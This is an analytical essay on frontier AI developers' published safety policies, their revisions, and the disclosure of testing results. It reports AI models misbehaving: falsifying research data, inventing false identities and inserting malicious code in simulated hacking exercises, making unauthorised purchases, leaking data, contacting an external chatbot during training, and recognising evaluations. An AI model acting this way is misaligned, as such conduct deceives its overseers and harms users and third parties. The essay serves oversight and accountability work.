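Supporters of publication argue that a company that publishes its limits before it has a finished model and a launch date should find them harder to abandon later, because customers, staff and journalists will notice. However, the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own as a model approached a danger line. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) takes this as a sign that the voluntary system began to erode before governments had a durable replacement. In the starkest case, xAI's draft policy contained specific capability thresholds, its model Grok 4 exceeded the ones for cyberattacks in July 2025, and the final policy, published in August, left them out.

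Publishing a safety policy probably does make its promises harder to drop, although companies have still dropped some. OpenAI accepted costly monitoring for Astra, in line with its framework's rules for a Critical model. But it did so soon after the Hugging Face incident, when it had other strong reasons to be careful, so outsiders can't tell how much the policy contributed. Outsiders also know about the broken pledges only because the earlier versions of the policies were public, and Anthropic felt obliged to publish a long explanation when it gave up its own pledge.

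Supporters also say that outsiders can compare a company's conduct with its policy. This works well when the promise concerns something visible. For example, anyone could see that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card after undertaking to share evaluation results. But most of what a policy governs happens inside the company, and a vague promise is hard to check even against public evidence. Two of the researchers on the White House study separately answered the same 480 yes-or-no questions about whether companies had met parts of their commitments. They agreed on 363, or 76%, compared with the roughly 50% expected if both had answered at random. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to the wording of the commitments, which included promises as broad as "advancing privacy".

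A policy can also help staff raise concerns. An engineer who can point to a broken rule is in a stronger position than one who can only say she is worried. An internal rule would be enough for this, but publication gives her managers a further reason to listen, because a breach would embarrass the company if it came out. Little is known about how often staff use policies this way, and many companies have made it harder than necessary. Anthropic lets employees report breaches anonymously to its Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive who oversees the policy, and promises to protect them from retaliation. Stelling and colleagues gave it 90% for these arrangements. They gave OpenAI 25%, because its policy mentioned whistleblowing but made no commitment against retaliation.

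Another argument for publishing safety policies is that good practices may spread. Publishing a policy has become more common, although DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba and Mistral had still published none when the Future of Life Institute graded them. Good provisions have spread much less. A company that copied the best existing provision on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median, according to Stelling and colleagues. The gap is widest for governance, where that company would score 75% and the median is 20%. G42 has a management committee for AI risk and promises annual outside audits, and NVIDIA commits to regular safety drills, but the leading developers have mostly not adopted these practices. Banking and aviation have long used them, so the leading developers probably know about them. Companies further from the frontier may also find these promises easier to make, because they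 face less pressure to carry them out.

Weak practice can spread in the same way. Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic have all written policies under which they judge some risks or duties by comparison with what competitors do, so one company's lower standard can become a reason for another's. Public scoring has also had mixed effects. Five leading companies answered the Future of Life Institute's winter 2025 questionnaire, and *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) called this a win for transparency. Five companies also answered in 2026, but xAI, which had taken part before, did not.

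### The case against

Critics say that companies write their policies loosely enough to permit any launch. This is close to true of the most important clauses. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, and most left open whether they would pause, using phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate". But this is an objection to the drafting rather than to publication, since an unpublished policy could be just as vague and outsiders could not criticize it. Companies can also be precise when they choose. Ten of the twelve scored at least 50% for explaining how they decide whether to develop or release a model. The best existing clauses on security would together score 74%, compared with 40% for those on preventing misuse, perhaps because security engineers already had established standards to borrow.

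A harder problem is that the thresholds depend on immature tests. One of the most direct ways to measure biological risk is an uplift trial, which compares how well people do a task with and without a model's help. The Future of Life Institute found that no company had run such a trial on the flagship model the institute graded. A year earlier, the institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) found that only three of seven companies reported substantive tests for capabilities linked to large-scale dangers, and a reviewer warned that even those tests fell short of basic risk assessment standards. A company that publishes an exact limit today may later find that the limit is in the wrong place, and it must then keep a bad rule or face accusations of backsliding.

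Some vagueness is therefore honest, but a developer can still commit to a response when the tests give no clear answer, such as treating the model as though it had crossed the threshold. OpenAI came close to this when it announced, before it had confirmed the designation, that Astra might be Critical. Publication also gives outside scientists a chance to find faults in a threshold before anyone relies on it. Keeping policies secret would not make the tests more mature, and fewer people would have the chance to improve them.

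A published policy may also reassure people without protecting them. Wang and colleagues warn that a public commitment can give the illusion of significant action when a company has changed nothing. The White House set up no way to monitor the promises it obtained. On protecting model weights from theft, eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero, and the average was 17%. (The paper also gives an average of 22.9%, but that figure is inconsistent with the individual scores it reports.) A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence, and companies have good reasons not to describe their security in detail. Even so, at least one company had published enough to satisfy each of the three indicators, so the others could probably have disclosed more without making theft easier.

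None of these studies measured whether anyone felt reassured. Members of the public would take little comfort from reading that the best company in the industry earned a C+. The greater danger is that legislators might delay a law because the companies appear to be handling the problem. So far, several legislators have instead used the voluntary policies as a basis for legal duties. This would have been harder if each company had kept its policy private.

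Opponents also argue that publication favours large firms, which can afford the staff to write and defend such documents. The White House study seems to support this argument. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, took the top six places and averaged 74%, while the other ten companies averaged 41%. The transparency index suggests otherwise. Writer and AI21 Labs, two much smaller companies that sell mainly to businesses, ranked behind IBM, and the five Forum members in the index all finished in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that the big companies want to avoid a very low score but have little to gain from a very high one.

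The main burden of a safety policy is probably carrying it out, which is far more expensive than writing it because testing, security and monitoring need specialists and computing power. A small company whose models come nowhere near a threshold should not have to pay for all of that, so duties should match the models a company builds. Wang and colleagues recommend something similar, having found that the White House had asked companies to protect model weights even though most of them did not develop models.

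The free-speech objection applies only to laws that compel publication. The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to make companies speak as well as to silence them. Since *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), American courts have generally allowed rules that make businesses state plain, uncontroversial facts about what they sell, but they are much more suspicious of rules that make businesses express opinions. A California law required large social media companies to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and disinformation. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court held that these requirements were probably unconstitutional because they forced companies to take positions on contested subjects.

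An AI developer could raise the same objection about catastrophic risk, on which experts disagree sharply. California's law on frontier models, SB 53, requires a large developer to publish how it "approaches" setting thresholds, according to the passage METR quotes, so the developer describes its own method and need not endorse the state's view. This is a reasonable but incomplete reply to the objection, because the social media companies would also have been describing their own policies. The objection is weaker against a law that requires the dates and results of tests than against one that requires a company's opinion of how dangerous its product is.

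## Disclosing changes to a safety policy

All twelve companies that METR compared provide for revising their policies, so each can later change what it has promised. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026. People who rely on a clause need to know when it changes and whether the change affects the promise or only the wording.

### Four kinds of change

A material modification is a change to a published safety policy that alters what the developer has committed to do. One test is whether a model or safeguard that would have failed under the old text would pass under the new one, or the reverse. In May 2025 Anthropic amended a footnote listing the people its security measures did not have to stop. The footnote had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new version excluded any insider who was either sophisticated or state-compromised.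 Anthropic called this a minor revision, but it was material because security that fell short of the old standard could meet the new one.

A clarification changes a policy's wording without changing what the developer has committed to do. In April 2026 Anthropic added a sentence confirming that it could pause development whenever it saw fit, even if the policy did not require a pause, which weakened no existing commitment. The same update clarified a threshold for AI that compresses two years of AI progress into one. Some readers had taken this to mean that researchers would become twice as productive. Anthropic said it meant that AI capabilities would improve twice as fast, which is probably harder to reach, because doubling researchers' output does not double their supply of chips. To those readers, the clarification raised the threshold, although Anthropic explained both readings and said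 that the substance had not significantly changed.

Developers sometimes reinterpret a policy without changing its text, and comparing versions will not reveal this. Anthropic's early policy named placeholder tasks for testing how well a model could work on its own. The company switched to other tests without amending the policy, and acknowledged in October 2024 that the old wording could be read as requiring an amendment.

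A developer makes a one-off exception when it departs from its safety policy for one model or one deadline without changing the policy's wording or usual meaning. Outsiders can object in time if the developer announces the exception beforehand, but if they learn of it later, as with Anthropic's late tests in 2024, it is a breach of the policy.

### Commitment against flexibility

Developers wrote their first thresholds for models that did not yet exist, and some of what they promised turned out to be impossible. Anthropic's first policy called for tests with a safety margin large enough to cover a sixfold increase in a model's scale. A year later the company admitted that one set of its tests had not been designed to establish that margin, and that its techniques could not predict it with confidence. OpenAI had a similar problem with its method of checking safeguards, which was to rerun its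 capability tests with the safeguards switched on. It later called this method flawed. A low score on such a test may show only that the model refused those particular questions, and a determined attacker would try others, so continuing to use a test like this does not make anyone safer.

The case for commitment is that if a developer can rewrite a rule once following it becomes expensive, the rule prevents only what the developer did not want to do anyway. In *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott showed how commitments can fail even when everyone means well. Suppose a government wants nobody to live on a certain plain, so it announces that it will not build flood defences there. People who expect it to relent build houses anyway, and once the houses are standing, the defences are worth building. An AI developer's investors and staff may also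 expect it to relent, and so pay for data centres and plan around a launch date. By the time a model crosses the threshold for a pause, pausing would cost so much that revising the policy looks reasonable.

Defenders of flexibility can answer that a company locked into a mistaken rule will either break it openly or follow it pointlessly. They are right about mistaken rules, but the two sides disagree about how often companies revise a rule because they have learned something and how often because it has become harder to follow. Outsiders can't observe a company's motives, but they can look at when it made its revisions and compare what it loosened with what it tightened.

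### OpenAI's revision of April 2025

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) was the trial version that the company replaced sixteen months later. The main differences are these.

| Subject | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Levels of risk | Low, medium, high, critical | High and Critical |
| Release | Only if the model scores medium or lower with its safeguards | A High model may go out once its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk |
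| Further development | Only if the model scores high or lower with its safeguards | At Critical, OpenAI halts until it has specified adequate safeguards |
| Persuasion | Tracked, with its own thresholds | Left to other policies |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Tracked | Under research, without thresholds |
| Safety drills | Included | "Deprioritized" in favour of continuous attack testing |
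| Release of a risky model by a rival | No provision | OpenAI may lower its requirements, on conditions |

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explained that the company could now improve models more often, sometimes without a major training run, and needed automated tests that could keep up. The company also wanted to focus on the most serious risks. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online review from the time, found the new structure more sensible and welcomed the framework's attention to models that misbehave during internal use. But it objected that the framework did not state how sure OpenAI had to be that a safeguard worked, and so committed the company to little.

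The provision on rivals drew more criticism. OpenAI reasoned that its own safeguards prevent less harm if an equally dangerous model is already available without them, because an attacker whom ChatGPT refuses can use that model instead. Fortune (2025) reported criticism from Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, among others. The worry is that developers will cite one another's laxity to justify lowering their own standards. To guard against this, OpenAI must confirm the rival's release, acknowledge any adjustment, judge that loosening its safeguards would not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and stay more protective than the rival. The last condition is weaker than it sounds, since it only requires OpenAI to be more careful than the least careful company.

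OpenAI also has its Safety Advisory Group consider the risk already created by other companies' models when deciding whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. A rival's release could therefore lower the standard in an ordinary safety review, possibly without ever triggering the duty to acknowledge an adjustment. OpenAI listed the new provision under the verb "clarify" in its change log, but the change was material by the test above because a model could now be released with weaker safeguards than the same policy would otherwise require.

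OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework. It argued that the framework covers only severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, and that persuasion did not fit. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, was unconvinced and pointed to the old Critical threshold, which described a model that could persuade almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interest. He has a point, since a model that persuasive could surely cause harm that severe. OpenAI's better argument was that much of the problem needs society-wide remedies, which testing a single model cannot provide.

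OpenAI's policy on persuasion is now spread across several documents, so a reader who compares only the two versions of its Preparedness Framework will miss changes made elsewhere. OpenAI moved part of the subject to its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, and rewrote that document in October 2026 around five values. It admitted at the time that its current models did not yet fully reflect the new version, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. By then, "harmful manipulation" had reappeared in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote partly to meet European rules. OpenAI describes its approach there as exploratory and relies mainly on monitoring after release.

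OpenAI released its model o3 the day after it published the revision, and o3's system card was the first it wrote under the new rules. The Decoder noted that the revision came shortly after reports that OpenAI had cut its safety testing time considerably. This does not prove that OpenAI changed the rules for o3's benefit, and the company rated o3 below High in every category it still tracked. But OpenAI did not say in the announcement or the framework whether it already had o3's results when it finalized the new text.

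### Anthropic's revision of February 2026

Anthropic's pledge to pause had exceptions from the start. The 2023 policy allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions substantially in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing towards catastrophe, but only in consultation with governments. In October 2024, six months before OpenAI added a similar clause, Anthropic widened the exceptions in a footnote. Under the footnote, if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards, but it would acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

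Version 3.0 went much further. Anthropic now lists what it will do by itself separately from what it recommends for the whole industry, and many of the strictest safeguards are among the recommendations. An appendix covers competitors. Anthropic no longer promises to pause if it lacks adequate safeguards, unless it has a significant lead over its competitors. It has replaced the old conditions with published Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a set of goals on which it reports progress. Unlike the old conditions, these goals do not stop a launch if Anthropic misses them. By 2 April it had met two of them by launching a set of ambitious research projects and completing an internal report.

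Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do useful safety research. AI Productivity's *Anthropic Releases Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0 with New Safety Roadmap* reported that Anthropic also found capability thresholds "far more ambiguous" than it had expected. A company will struggle to keep a promise to stop at a threshold if it cannot tell whether a model has crossed it.

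Chris Painter of METR, who had seen an early draft, told *Time* that he understood the change but worried that without fixed thresholds the danger could grow slowly, with no single moment to set off an alarm. Vaughan found something similar at NASA. Another objection is that the condition, a clear lead, is least likely to be met when the race is closest, which is also when the pressure to cut corners is greatest. Anthropic can fairly reply that pausing alone would also achieve least then. Both arguments seem sound as far as they go, but the policy still depends on Anthropic's own view of how far ahead it is. Outsiders can at least ask for that view, with a date and reasons, whenever the company relies on it.

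Anthropic made this change when one of its models was close to a threshold in the policy. On 10 February it announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold for automated AI research, but that ruling this out was becoming difficult. Under the policy then in force, if a model crossed that threshold, Anthropic would have had to make a full case that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. Two weeks later Anthropic replaced the policy. The timing is weaker evidence that Anthropic was avoiding this requirement than it looks, because Anthropic had disclosed the difficulty itself and had published a report the same day on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, which covered much of what the full case would have.

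Anthropic's policy page links to marked-up comparisons for several small updates, including the 2025 footnote, but lists none for version 3.0. When a company rewrites a whole document, an automatic comparison shows little but crossed-out text. A table that sets each old promise beside its replacement, or marks it as dropped, would be more useful.

### OpenAI's changes after August 2026

In its April 2025 framework, OpenAI said that for Critical models it would halt further development until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard. It also said it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI disclosed on 7 August that it could no longer rule out the Critical level for Astra. On 18 August it promised to "evolve" the framework. It restarted its largest training run on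 28 August, designated Astra as Critical on 1 September and released it two days later. It appears not to have published a new version of the framework by late November.

OpenAI's defence on the first statement is reasonable. It paused much of its work on Astra, and by the time it confirmed the designation it had described the safeguards that a Critical model needs. But it described them in blog posts, and some training and testing of Astra had continued after 7 August. Whether that counts as a halt depends on when the duty began and whether the posts set a standard, and OpenAI decided both questions itself. OpenAI did not break a promise on the second statement, because it had written only that it "expected" to update the framework first. But it reached the Critical level before it had rewritten the rules for that level, which readers of the 2025 text had reason to think would not happen.

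Most of OpenAI's changes since August have been stricter than the old text, and a company should not have to wait for a new edition of its policy before tightening security. But rules scattered across posts are hard to follow. In August OpenAI said staff were expected to pause an activity if they could not show within thirty minutes that a top-priority monitoring alarm about it was false. On 20 September an agent in training slipped a question out to an external chatbot. The monitors caught this within fifteen minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but OpenAI stopped the job only after two and a half hours, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Perhaps the alarm was not top-priority, or staff missed the limit. In November OpenAI described a new control that stops a model's output within 35 seconds, but that time is counted from when somebody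 gives the order. An outsider can't tell whether the thirty-minute rule still applies.

OpenAI has two safety frameworks, and it has named the *Frontier Governance Framework*, not the Preparedness Framework, as its framework under California law. That law gives developers thirty days to publish and justify a material modification. Both documents describe the most dangerous level of hacking ability in nearly the same words, but only the Preparedness Framework contains the explicit instruction to halt development. If OpenAI softened that instruction, it might argue that the deadline did not apply.

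### What to ask for when a policy changes

Six requests cover most of what went unexplained in these cases.

| Request | What it is for | Who should receive it, and when |
|---|---|---|
| A marked-up comparison, with each change labelled as looser, tighter or neither | Finding the changes, including any that the company calls clarifications | Public, before the change takes effect |
| The dates of adoption and of taking effect | Comparing the change with test and launch dates | Public, at once |
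| The approver | Seeing whether the person who decides on launches also changed the rule | Public, by role |
| The reason, with the evidence | Letting other experts check it | Public, with security details only for a regulator |
| The pending models affected | Seeing which launch the change makes easier | Regulator or independent assessor at once, public at release |
| Whether anyone knew those models' test results | Judging whether the results prompted the change | Regulator or independent assessor at once, public at release |

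The comparison should also cover changes in interpretation. A developer that changes how it interprets an existing clause can add a dated note to the policy saying so.

It matters who approves a change to a safety policy, because companies assign that decision differently. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group reviews a proposed change and the company's leadership decides. The same leadership appoints the group's members and makes the launch decision. Under Anthropic's policy as it stood in 2025, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer proposed changes, and the board approved them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. A board has less to lose from a late launch than the executives who set the date, though it can still be wrong.

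Companies will object most to naming pending models, since a rival could learn what they are about to release. Delaying disclosure until release deals with that. The question about test results takes one line to answer, and there is a precedent in clinical research. Statisticians may revise their plan for analysing a drug trial, but under international guidance from 1998, they should settle it before they learn which patients received the drug, and record when each happened. A developer could likewise record when it settled a threshold and when it learned a model's scores.

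### A sound change one week before launch

Suppose a policy rates a model High on biological risk if it answers 80% of a set of laboratory questions correctly. A week before a launch, a new trial shows that novices helped by such a model still fail at the lab work itself. The developer raises the threshold to 90%. Its new model scored 84%, so the developer can now release it without the extra safeguards that a High rating requires.

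The science may be entirely right, and keeping the old threshold would mean needless refusals for honest biologists and weeks of safety staff's time spent on the wrong danger. But perhaps nobody would have questioned the 80% threshold if the model had scored 76%. A developer that re-examines its thresholds only when a model fails them will find only the errors that block a launch. The policy will then get weaker with each correction, even if every correction is sound.

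Answers to the six requests would make this public but would not settle it. Outsiders could ask when the trial began, since a study planned months before the score came in is much less suspicious than one commissioned afterward. They could also ask whether the developer has ever lowered a threshold on similar evidence. The developer should publish the result under both versions of the policy with the release, so that readers learn that the model passed only under the new one.

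Most of the difficulty would disappear if a looser threshold applied only from the next model onward, and any model whose results were already known had to meet the old one. This would often be a small burden, because developers can reuse many safeguards from earlier launches. Where it would mean a long delay, an independent assessor could review the trial and approve using the new threshold sooner. Developers could still revise a threshold shortly before a launch, so the rule avoids an objection companies may raise to a ban on late revisions, which is that they release models so often that some launch is always close.

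Anthropic has twice changed its safety policy shortly before a launch. Eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it launched under the standard, it loosened that standard by widening the exclusions in its security footnote. In May 2026, two weeks before it released Claude Fable 5, it revised its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. The only reason it gave in its public summary was that the new wording would "better track the threat model of concern", which leaves unclear whether the threshold went up or down. Both changes may well have been right. Anthropic published marked-up comparisons for both, but in its summaries it did not mention the coming models or what their tests had already shown.

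## Disclosing what the safety review tested and found

Outsiders can learn little from a capability threshold until they know how the developer tested a model against it. A developer could write "the model did not reach High" after months of work by specialists or after one afternoon of automated questions. Seven facts would help a reader tell these cases apart. The developer should know all of them by the launch date, and they would fit on a page.

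| Fact | A useful answer | The risk without it |
|---|---|---|
| Version | The released model, or an earlier version with its date | The developer may have gone on training the model after the test |
| Length | Start and end dates, with the number of trials or hours of expert work | A short test can miss a rare failure |
| Safeguards | Which were on and which were off | A refusal can look like inability |
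| Testers | The teams and outside organisations, and who paid them | Readers can't judge their skill or independence |
| Threshold | The result that would have counted as crossing it | The developer can explain away a high score |
| Omissions | Planned tests that nobody ran, with the reason | Readers may assume that the model passed them |
| Disagreement | Reviewers' objections and the developer's reply | A close call looks unanimous |

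### How many trials it takes to find a rare failure

Suppose a model does something harmful once in every 1,000 uses on average. If the trials are independent, meaning that the result of one does not affect the next, the chance that none of them shows the harm is 0.999 raised to the power of the number of trials. A tester who runs 1,000 trials therefore has about a 37% chance of seeing nothing wrong. With 3,000 trials, the chance falls to about 5%.

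As a rule of thumb, after a run of trials with no failures, statisticians can be about 95% confident that the true failure rate is below three divided by the number of trials. A run of 3,000 trials with no failures therefore supports at most the claim that the model fails less than once in 1,000 uses. If customers used the model ten million times a day, it could still fail almost 10,000 times a day.

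OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test by Apollo Research in which Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, had done so in 36 of 100. A hundred runs were plenty to expose the older model, but if Apollo had run Astra only a hundred times, it would have had about an 84% chance of seeing no falsification.

Computers can run many trials at once, so a developer can partly make up for a short testing period with more computing power. Work that depends on people is harder to speed up. A biologist needs time to check whether a model's advice would work in a laboratory, and a skilled attacker needs time to try one approach after another. When a trial fails, staff have to find out why, correct the model and test it again, so a team with one week may find a failure late and have time only to record it.

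The calculation is also optimistic, because real trials are rarely independent. Testers often repeat a few scenarios many times. If a model always fails in one scenario out of 1,000 and never in the others, a test with 30 scenarios will miss the problem about 97% of the time, even if testers run each one a hundred times. A developer should therefore publish the number of different scenarios as well as the number of trials. A low average failure rate is also weak evidence that a model will resist attackers, who look for the exact requests that make it fail.

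The calculation also assumes that a model fails as often in tests as in ordinary use, but a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual. Apollo found that, at Astra's highest reasoning setting, its written reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 50.6% of samples. If a model recognised half of its tests and behaved perfectly in those, 1,000 trials would provide only as much evidence as 500, and they would miss a one-in-1,000 failure about 61% of the time. If it recognised every test and behaved perfectly, no number of trials would reveal the failure. Nobody yet knows how much this awareness changes Astra's behaviour.

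### Shorter tests at OpenAI

OpenAI's testers had one week to check GPT-4o for catastrophic risks before the May 2024 launch date that the company's leaders had set. This review was the first big test of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. The Washington Post reported that some of the safety team felt pressured to hurry, and quoted one person as saying, "We basically failed at the process." It also reported that OpenAI had sent employees invitations to a launch party before testing began.

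The tests may still have been adequate. Many employees expected the model to pass, and a member of the preparedness team said that a week had been enough, although he admitted that the timing was "squeezed". His team had rehearsed beforehand and booked evaluators in several cities. In April, it had also agreed with executives that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested.

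The fallback plan was a good idea because a company with something else to launch has less reason to pass a doubtful model. But it could work only if the testers had time to find a problem and the Safety Advisory Group had time to consider it. The team had warned the group that its time would be limited. OpenAI said it had not cut corners, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for staff and committed to allowing more time in future.

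Nine months later, the Financial Times reported that testers had spent six months on GPT-4 but had only days for o3, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. The newspaper's sources also complained that OpenAI had committed to fine-tuning its models for some tests but had done so only with older, less capable ones. Fine-tuning here means training a model further on specialised data to see how dangerous a determined user could make it. Another complaint was that OpenAI tested checkpoints, which are versions saved during training, and then released a later version. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, praised the fine-tuning commitment but said the public deserved to know if the company was not keeping it, as quoted in Outsource Accelerator's *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time*.

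OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient, that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models, and that no standard required fine-tuning. Johannes Heidecke, then its head of safety systems, said the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness. When the newsletter Obsolete asked about the story, an OpenAI spokesperson pointed to the revised Preparedness Framework.

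The answer about automation is convincing for tests made up of thousands of similar trials, but much less so for expert work. Outsiders could check the answer about checkpoints if OpenAI reran a sample of the tests on each final model and published how the results differed. The contrast between six months and a few days is striking, but hard to interpret without knowing how many people and trials each test involved.

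OpenAI has since done some of what its critics wanted. For gpt-oss, a model it released for anyone to download in 2025, it used fine-tuning to estimate the worst that a malicious user could do. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), outside experts spent several weeks reviewing the method, and OpenAI published which of their recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others. This test matters most for downloadable models, because the company cannot stop anyone from retraining them. Outside testing can still be very short. In 2026, Apollo had three days to test a "near-final" version of Astra. OpenAI disclosed this in its own system card, whereas in 2024 and 2025 readers had depended on leaks for such information.

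### Gemini 2.5 Pro's late model card

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without publishing any safety results. On 3 April, Tulsee Doshi, its head of product for Gemini, said that the release was "experimental" and that Google had already run safety tests, TIME reported. A few days earlier, Google had given the model to all of its hundreds of millions of free users.

Google published the first model card 22 days after the release, with only a brief section on safety. On 28 April it added a 17-page document of specific results, including a finding that the model had made "significant" but not yet dangerous gains in areas such as hacking. The document mentioned outside testers without naming them. According to Nolan (2025), *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, a longer report seems to have followed in late June.

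In August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter, published by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google of breaking the commitments it made at the Seoul summit. They asked Google to treat a model as deployed once the public could use it, to publish safety reports on a set timetable, and to name the government agencies and other outsiders who had tested each model, with the dates. Google DeepMind replied that it was fulfilling its commitments and that its models went through rigorous checks. It named three outside testers, including Apollo, and said it had also shared the model with the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body. The institute received the model only after its release.

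Whether Google broke its Seoul commitments depends on how strictly one reads them. Google had promised to be open about its safety evaluations unless this would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit. The wording that Nolan and Kahn (2025) quote in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* sets no deadline, so Google could argue that it was merely slow. But neither exception justifies the delay. Google says it ran tests before the release, and it later published results, so it could probably have published at least a summary on release day. By 28 April, people had been using the model for more than a month.

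The request for a clear definition of deployment was probably the most useful of the three, because companies can avoid a reporting promise by describing a release as something else. Google, for example, called its model experimental. OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1 in 2025, saying it was "not a frontier model", a claim outsiders could at least test against published scores. OpenAI also took 22 days to publish a report on its Deep Research tool. But in September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published system cards on the day they released their newest models.

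### Results before and after safeguards

A model may fail to give dangerous help because it can't or because it refuses. The difference matters because people can often get round a refusal. Users find jailbreaks, which are prompts that defeat a model's safety training, and anyone who stole the model's weights could retrain it not to refuse. In *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025), Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, therefore argue that companies should test each model both before and after applying safety mitigations, and report both sets of results.

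The first test uses a version of the model that refuses nothing, and estimates the harm someone could do after defeating every safeguard. The second uses the version customers get, and shows how well its safeguards hold up. Either result can mislead on its own, so the researchers explain what to conclude from each combination of results.

| | Safeguards hold | Safeguards often fail |
|---|---|---|
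| **No dangerous ability found** | Probably safe to release, even for download | May be safe to release, but the next model will need better safeguards |
| **Dangerous ability found** | May be safe as an online service if the weights are secure | Not safe to release until the safeguards improve |

They tried this on four models of the time. Because they had no access to versions without safeguards, they estimated ability with chemistry questions that were mild enough for the models to answer. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both scored between 70% and 75%. The researchers then rewrote the questions as requests that someone building a chemical weapon might make. GPT-4o complied with about half of these, and o1 with fewer than 15%. Someone who saw only the first result would have thought the two models equally risky. Knowing chemistry is far from being able to make a weapon, however. *Mind the Mitigation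 Gap* (2025), the shorter version of the paper, also calls the exercise's cut-off scores arbitrary.

Developers often train a model to be capable and to refuse harmful requests at the same time, so no earlier version without safeguards may exist, and they would have to build one for the proposed test. That costs money, but OpenAI has built such versions for outside biologists, so leading developers can evidently do it. Testing the safeguards can show that they fail but can't prove that they will hold, because new jailbreaks keep appearing. Testers should at least attack the safeguards as a determined user would.

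When Bowen and colleagues reviewed company practice in early 2025, they praised only OpenAI's report on o1 for giving detailed results both with and without safeguards. Anthropic reported on versions that rarely refused, and Google on versions with safeguards. Outside testers also mostly saw models with safeguards. By November 2025, OpenAI said it had given testers in biology and cybersecurity both versions. The comparison became more relevant in September 2026, when Anthropic released one model in two forms, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, with different levels of safeguards (Anthropic, *System Card*, 2026). Customers of one form would learn very little about its safeguards from results for the other.

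### What the Astra system card contains

OpenAI's system card for Astra gives at least some information on all seven facts in the checklist, although critics allege that the company failed to publish some risk assessments it was obliged to publish for the model. The card reports that Astra crossed the Critical threshold in cybersecurity and describes what the model can do at that level. For many tests, the card also states which safeguards were on.

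One set of OpenAI results shows why that is useful. OpenAI placed its models in simulated workplaces, with email, web browsing and sales software, and counted outcomes such as unauthorised purchases and leaked data. GPT-5.6 Sol caused these in 18.8% of cases. With written instructions on when to ask the user for approval, its rate fell to 8.0%. Astra depended much less on the instructions, with a rate of 3.4% without them and 3.0% with them. They did not reduce Astra's rate of leaking data, which was 4.3% without them and 4.5% with them.

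The phrase "without safeguards" can be misleading, however. In several of the card's tests, OpenAI switched off the filters and monitoring around the model but left its training to refuse in place. Bowen and colleagues' first test would remove that training as well.

The card also includes outsiders' results, and some of them are much less reassuring than OpenAI's own. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test that gave models extremely hard hacking problems with an easier but forbidden target nearby. At its highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the forbidden target 55.4% of the time, and Astra never did. The UK AI Security Institute put Astra through simulated hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra misbehaved in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out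 more explicitly. The misbehavior included inventing false identities and trying to slip malicious code into other people's software.

Nobody was harmed, because the institute simulated everything. Astra's reasoning often mentioned the possibility of a simulation, and the institute does not yet know whether Astra would act the same way in a real network. But a reader who saw only OpenAI's result of zero might have concluded that Astra reliably stays within bounds.

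OpenAI also discloses some of what its testing left out. It stopped using two older tests of whether hidden instructions in web pages or documents could mislead a model, because recent models had become too good at them. It also says that its measurements of communication between AI agents do not cover contact between agents working for the same user, although staff had seen such contact inside the company.

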